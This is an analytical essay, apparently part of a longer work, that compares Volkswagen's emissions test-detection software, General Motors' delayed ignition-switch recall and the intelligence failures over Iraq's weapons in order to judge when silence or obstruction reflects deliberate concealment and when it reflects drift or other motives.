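In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within it. California's regulators then tested the Volkswagens on rollers in a laboratory, and they passed.

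For more than a year after the researchers published their results, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars, but the repair made little difference.

A random fault was never a plausible explanation. If a fault switched off the exhaust treatment at random in nine drives out of ten, a car would pass five laboratory tests in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. Driving conditions were a better excuse, because hills, cold and hard acceleration can make any diesel dirtier than in a gentle laboratory test.

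California's regulators tested that excuse by repeatedly running one part of the standard laboratory test. The laboratory had no hills or bad weather, and the exhaust system was hot enough to work, but emissions kept rising. The regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models unless Volkswagen explained why. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software to detect an emissions test.

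The software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. During a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched those of a test, the car cleaned its exhaust fully. Otherwise it cleaned the exhaust much less.

Software that detects an emissions test is strong evidence of intent because the engine doesn't need it to run. Carelessness might leave an exhaust system too weak for real roads, and so might rewarding engineers only for passing the test, but neither is likely to produce software that checks whether the car is being tested. American rules let a carmaker reduce exhaust treatment to protect the engine, but the carmaker has to tell regulators, and Volkswagen hadn't.

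Other software is harder to judge. Many diesels sold in Europe cut back their exhaust treatment in cold weather, and the European test took place at 20 to 30°C. The makers said that this protected the engine, which is a real concern, so the overlap with the test temperatures might be either intended or a convenient coincidence. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice held that such software could be an illegal defeat device, but software can break the rules even if nobody designed it to fool a test.

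Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts. According to that statement, supervisors in the engine department realized in 2006 that they couldn't meet the new American emissions limits with a diesel that customers would want. They had engineers adapt software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, that detected when a car was being tested. Some engineers objected that autumn, and a senior manager told them to carry on and not to get caught. In 2012 engineers suspected that cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out parts, so they made the detection more precise. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document that explained the problem. In August 2015, about 40 employees who expected an order to preserve their records deleted thousands of documents.

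The instruction not to get caught plays the same role as the written instruction in the resident's calculation. It also shows that the silence was strategic from the start, rather than a habit that someone later exploited.

The harder question was how far up the company the knowledge went. In October 2015 the head of Volkswagen's American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. American courts later sent two employees to prison, the engineer James Liang and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud.

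Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, denied knowing about the software. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, alleging that subordinates had told him of the cheating in 2014 and again in July 2015. His German trial opened in September 2024 and stopped a few weeks later, after he was injured in an accident. Volkswagen made the milder claim that from late July 2015 he had failed to find out promptly and fully what the software did, and he agreed to pay the company about €11 million. If that was all he did, it may have been deliberate ignorance or poor management.

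### A switch that nobody fixed

In 2002 General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate. GM didn't begin recalling the cars until February 2014. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

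Outsiders saw complaints about stalling and several crashes in which airbags failed to inflate. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, considered opening a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. The crashes might not have been the kind that sets off airbags, GM might have had a defect that it didn't understand, or it might have understood the defect and kept quiet.

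GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. His report, released in June 2014, describes engineers who knew by 2004 that the cars could stall but classified this as a customer convenience issue because drivers could still steer. As a result, GM didn't treat the problem as urgent and decided whether to fix it based on cost. One committee after another took up the problem and closed it. In 2005 GM rejected a better switch that would have cost about 90 cents more per car. The people making these decisions didn't realize that the airbags depended on the position of the switch.

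Valukas found that employees had names for this behavior. In the "GM nod," everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute," employees folded their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's.

This fits incentive drift well. GM acknowledged the stalling to journalists in 2005, which would be odd if it were hiding a defect it knew was deadly. The small acts of concealment also had local reasons. When GM advised dealers that year to tell customers to lighten their key rings, its bulletin avoided the word "stall", which might have made the problem sound like a matter for a recall. An employee who worked on the bulletin told Valukas that he had been reluctant to push safety issues because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

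In April 2006 Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved a stiffer version without giving it a new part number, so GM's records showed the two versions as one part. Investigators later noticed that airbag failures were concentrated in cars built before 2008, but they couldn't see why because the switch seemed never to have changed. Mechanics also kept fitting old switches to newer cars, so GM eventually had to recall those cars too.

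An engineer might have kept the old part number to hide his original mistake or just to avoid paperwork. DeGiorgio testified in April 2013 that he knew of no change to the switch, and he later told Valukas's team that he didn't remember approving one, but his signature was on the approval. The false testimony makes deliberate hiding more likely, though he could also have forgotten signing the form after seven years.

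Outsiders solved both puzzles before GM did. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a crash that had killed two teenagers linked the position of the switch to the airbags. GM had his report in its files, but its investigators didn't use it. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, bought a replacement switch and compared it with the one from her car. The part numbers were the same, but the new switch had a longer spring and plunger.

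Valukas found a pattern of incompetence and neglect but no conspiracy to hide the facts. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that GM had paid for the report. Federal prosecutors in New York had no such tie to the company. In September 2015, as part of a $900 million settlement, GM accepted their account of its last two years of silence.

By their account, some GM employees knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. The law gave GM five working days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. Employees responsible for recalls kept the matter outside the normal process until GM was ready to present and explain it. Meanwhile, GM told NHTSA in at least two presentations that it dealt with safety defects promptly, and its dealers kept selling used cars with the defective switch as certified safe.

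The facts support different explanations for the early and later years. In 2005 the employees were avoiding cost and trouble, and they didn't know what they were hiding. After 2012 the delay depended on how outsiders would react, and someone was giving the regulator a misleading picture. That is strategic concealment, even though the people involved may have thought they were waiting for complete information. Prosecutors charged no individual, so no court has decided who intended what.

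### Weapons that did not exist

When the Gulf War ended in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to inspections. Iraq had a great deal to hide at first, and inspectors photographed a convoy carrying nuclear equipment away from a base they were inspecting. For years afterward, Iraq blocked searches and made admissions when inspectors confronted it with evidence, a pattern that American officials called "cheat and retreat". The inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in November 2002.

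In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterward, found no substantial stocks and no attempt to restart the nuclear program after 1991.

The presidential Silberman-Robb Commission examined how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* says it was reasonable to suspect hidden weapons given Iraq's record. In November 1990 analysts had seen no organized nuclear weapons program and concluded that a bomb was years away, but after the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than they had thought. The suspicion then "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some read evidence against their view as a sign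 that Iraq was still hiding them.

The conclusion analysts drew from Iraq's obstruction depended heavily on how they expected a state without hidden weapons to behave, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an analyst starts with an even chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a state with hidden weapons would obstruct inspectors 9 times in 10. If a state without them would obstruct inspectors only once in 10, the obstruction raises the chance of weapons to 90 per cent. If a state without them would do so 7 times in 10, for reasons of its own, the chance rises only to 56 per cent.

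The inspections of 2002 and 2003 should have lowered both estimates. Inspectors visited 411 sites and found no stockpiles. If they had a 70 per cent chance of finding any that existed, the first analyst's estimate should have dropped from 90 to 73 per cent, and the second's from 56 to 28 per cent.

The commission's clearest example concerns aluminum tubes that most agencies thought Iraq wanted for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and they had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets it had declared in 1996. Analysts called this explanation a cover story. But Iraq would certainly have said the same thing if it had wanted the tubes for rockets, so its statement could not make centrifuges more likely. The commission said this reasoning produced a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

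The agencies also had less evidence than they seemed to. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily briefings carried repeated reports on the same topics, which made the claims seem confirmed even when the reports came from a single source. Reports that shared a source should have counted once, like the resident's five reports in one lost box.

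The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a study of American policy on Iraq's nuclear program, disputes this. It argues that Washington had treated Iraq as the leading "rogue state" since the early 1990s and so never seriously considered the possibility that inspections had worked. It also points out that the commission didn't examine how politicians used the intelligence. The two accounts are partly compatible, because analysts can share an assumption without anyone ordering them to. The study acknowledges that its hypothesis rests on an incomplete record.

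### Why a disarmed state obstructed inspectors

The analysts' error does not explain why Iraq behaved as it did. Historians and political scientists have proposed three main reasons, and each would make it less surprising that Iraq was obstructive even though it had disarmed.

The best-known explanation is deterrence by doubt, the strategy that Baliga and Sjöström modeled. RFE/RL reported that the Iraq Survey Group found a policy of deliberate ambiguity, aimed mainly at Iran. Saddam Hussein's statements after his capture seemed to support this. History News Network's *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran* quotes agent George Piro's notes from June 2004, which record Saddam's belief that Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran". Many senior Iraqi officers had been unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed.

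That evidence is weaker than it looks. Iraq had publicly denied having such weapons for a decade. A denial that nobody believes can still create useful doubt, but if that was Saddam's aim, he should have hinted at it to people he trusted. Instead, he told the regime's leaders in a closed meeting in the late 1990s, "We have nothing; not even one screw." *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023), the source of that quotation, reports that scholars have found no trace of deterrence by doubt in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The general who coined the phrase later withdrew the claim and said that Western media reports had influenced him.

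The officers' uncertainty has another explanation. In late 2002 Saddam asked his ministers, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" One of them, Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, told the Survey Group that he began to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something, because he couldn't see why the Americans would be so threatening without irrefutable information. His doubts came from the Americans' confidence, so they are weak evidence about Saddam's strategy.

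Saddam did fear Iran, and this may have made him slower to reveal his weakness, but that is weak evidence that he planned to conceal it. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) notes that when his interrogators asked about weapons, he denied having any, and that he acknowledged it had been a mistake to destroy some of the old stock without UN supervision.

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist whose work Helfont summarizes, attributes the obstruction to Saddam's fear of a coup. In 1991 Saddam had given the job of hiding weapons to the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected him from his own army and party. Once the weapons were gone, inspectors wanted to know how Iraq had hidden them, which meant investigating that agency. By then the United States had backed a coup attempt, and its intelligence services had penetrated the inspection teams. Opening the agency's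 files to inspectors could have shown Saddam's enemies how to remove him.

If this explanation is right, Iraq should have resisted most where inspectors came close to Saddam. The Survey Group's findings largely fit this prediction. Before inspections, the agency's officers hid Saddam's orders, staff lists, and papers on his family, prisoners and human rights abuses. Conflict grew after 1995, when inspectors turned to palaces and sites linked to the regime's leaders. The Survey Group thought the 1998 breakdown would probably have happened whether or not Iraq still had weapons. It also noted that Western intelligence services had trouble telling ordinary security measures from efforts to hide weapons.

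Iraq failed to account for weapons it had already destroyed, which concern for Saddam's safety doesn't explain. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders were trapped by their earlier lies. Denying past programs kept the sanctions in place, but so did admitting them, because each admission proved that Iraq had lied before.

Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil had advised declaring only what outsiders already knew. In the summer of 1991, when the inspections proved unexpectedly thorough, Saddam ordered him to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq kept no adequate record, so it could never fully show what it had destroyed, much as a lamp seller who hasn't tested his stock can't prove that he hasn't.

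Iraq's officials also found it hard to tell the truth when their leaders wanted them to. *Cheater's Dilemma* attributes this to principal-agent problems, which arise when people who carry out orders have different interests or information from those who give them. Subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorized it. In the lecture *Cheaters Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes ministers in early 2003 pleading with their staff to believe that the order to cooperate was genuine. Some officials still hid documents, in a few cases in their own gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall.

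Even Iraq's attempts to avoid suspicion backfired. Though Iraq had no nerve gas, its officials received orders not to mention it in any communication. American intelligence also intercepted an order to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations as evidence of a cover-up. Helfont reports that the Iraqis were worried about residue from a program that had ended long before.

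### The evidence of August 1995

Kamil's flight to Jordan in August 1995 was close to an experiment, because Iraq's leaders suddenly had to assume that outsiders knew everything he knew. Within a week, an official had listed the weapons programs Kamil could reveal and noted which ones Iraq hadn't declared. Iraq then admitted all of them, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study based on Saddam's recorded meetings. That November, Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz told Saddam that Iraq now had to prove it had destroyed 200 biological bombs. A leader who wanted his enemies to think he might still have the bombs would presumably not have welcomed that task.

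Iraq's admissions fit a rule of confessing only what the other side already knows. Aziz and Kamil had debated how much to admit in front of Saddam that May. Aziz wanted to admit the biological program so that France and Russia could argue for lifting sanctions, while Kamil warned against revealing too much. In July Iraq had compromised by admitting that it had made biological agents but denying that it had put them in weapons.

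Iraq still used a cover story for the handover. Officials trucked hidden documents to a chicken farm that Kamil owned and led inspectors there, as if he alone had concealed them. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, which suggested that someone had thrown dirt over them. The handover convinced outsiders that Iraq was even better at deception than they had thought, but the CIA concluded years later that it had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face.

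The CIA recognized the problem in its 2006 review of its mistakes. In a passage that Time quotes, the agency wrote that once a party has proved an effective deceiver, that knowledge becomes "a heavy factor" in how analysts judge it. It was reasonable to give that knowledge heavy weight, but the analysts should also have asked how a former deceiver with nothing left to hide would act.

*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of Braut-Hegghammer's account but argues that she puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Iraq had little reason to confess if the United States would keep the sanctions anyway. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam concluded that sanctions would continue with or without inspectors. This explains the 1998 collapse in cooperation better than it explains the documents found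 in gardens.

The outsiders were partly right. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to resume his weapons programs once the sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. Iraq was also building missiles that exceeded the permitted range. In 1998 Saddam set up a committee to purge records of past programs. One document that Iraq refused to hand over described its use of chemical weapons against Iran, and officials feared that Iran would use it to claim compensation.

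Iraq's silence therefore had several causes, which changed over time. Until 1995 it was mostly strategic concealment of real programs and of the records that would have exposed them. Afterward it came from a mixture of secrecy about Saddam's security, fear of confessing, and officials who disobeyed or couldn't find proof. The least supported of the proposed motives is that Saddam wanted to deter enemies by keeping them unsure whether he had weapons. He may have kept such a plan to himself, but the recordings of his private meetings are a good place to look for one, so the lack of any mention there counts against it.

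### The three cases compared

| | Volkswagen | General Motors | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders saw | Cars that were clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road | Stalling cars and airbags that didn't inflate | Blocked inspections and weapons that Iraq couldn't account for |
| Rival explanations | A fault, driving conditions or cheating | Unrelated crashes, a misunderstood defect or a cover-up | Hidden weapons, or a disarmed state with other reasons to obstruct |
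| Evidence that decided it | Software that recognized the test, and orders to hide it | Committee records for the early years, and misleading presentations to the regulator for the later ones | Searches after the invasion, and Iraqi records and recordings |
| Best explanation | Design from the start | Drift, then design from about 2012 | Design until about 1995, then a mixture of secrecy, fear and disorder |
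| Still disputed | What the chief executive knew | Why the part number stayed the same, and who intended the later delay | How much each motive mattered, and whether politics shaped the intelligence |
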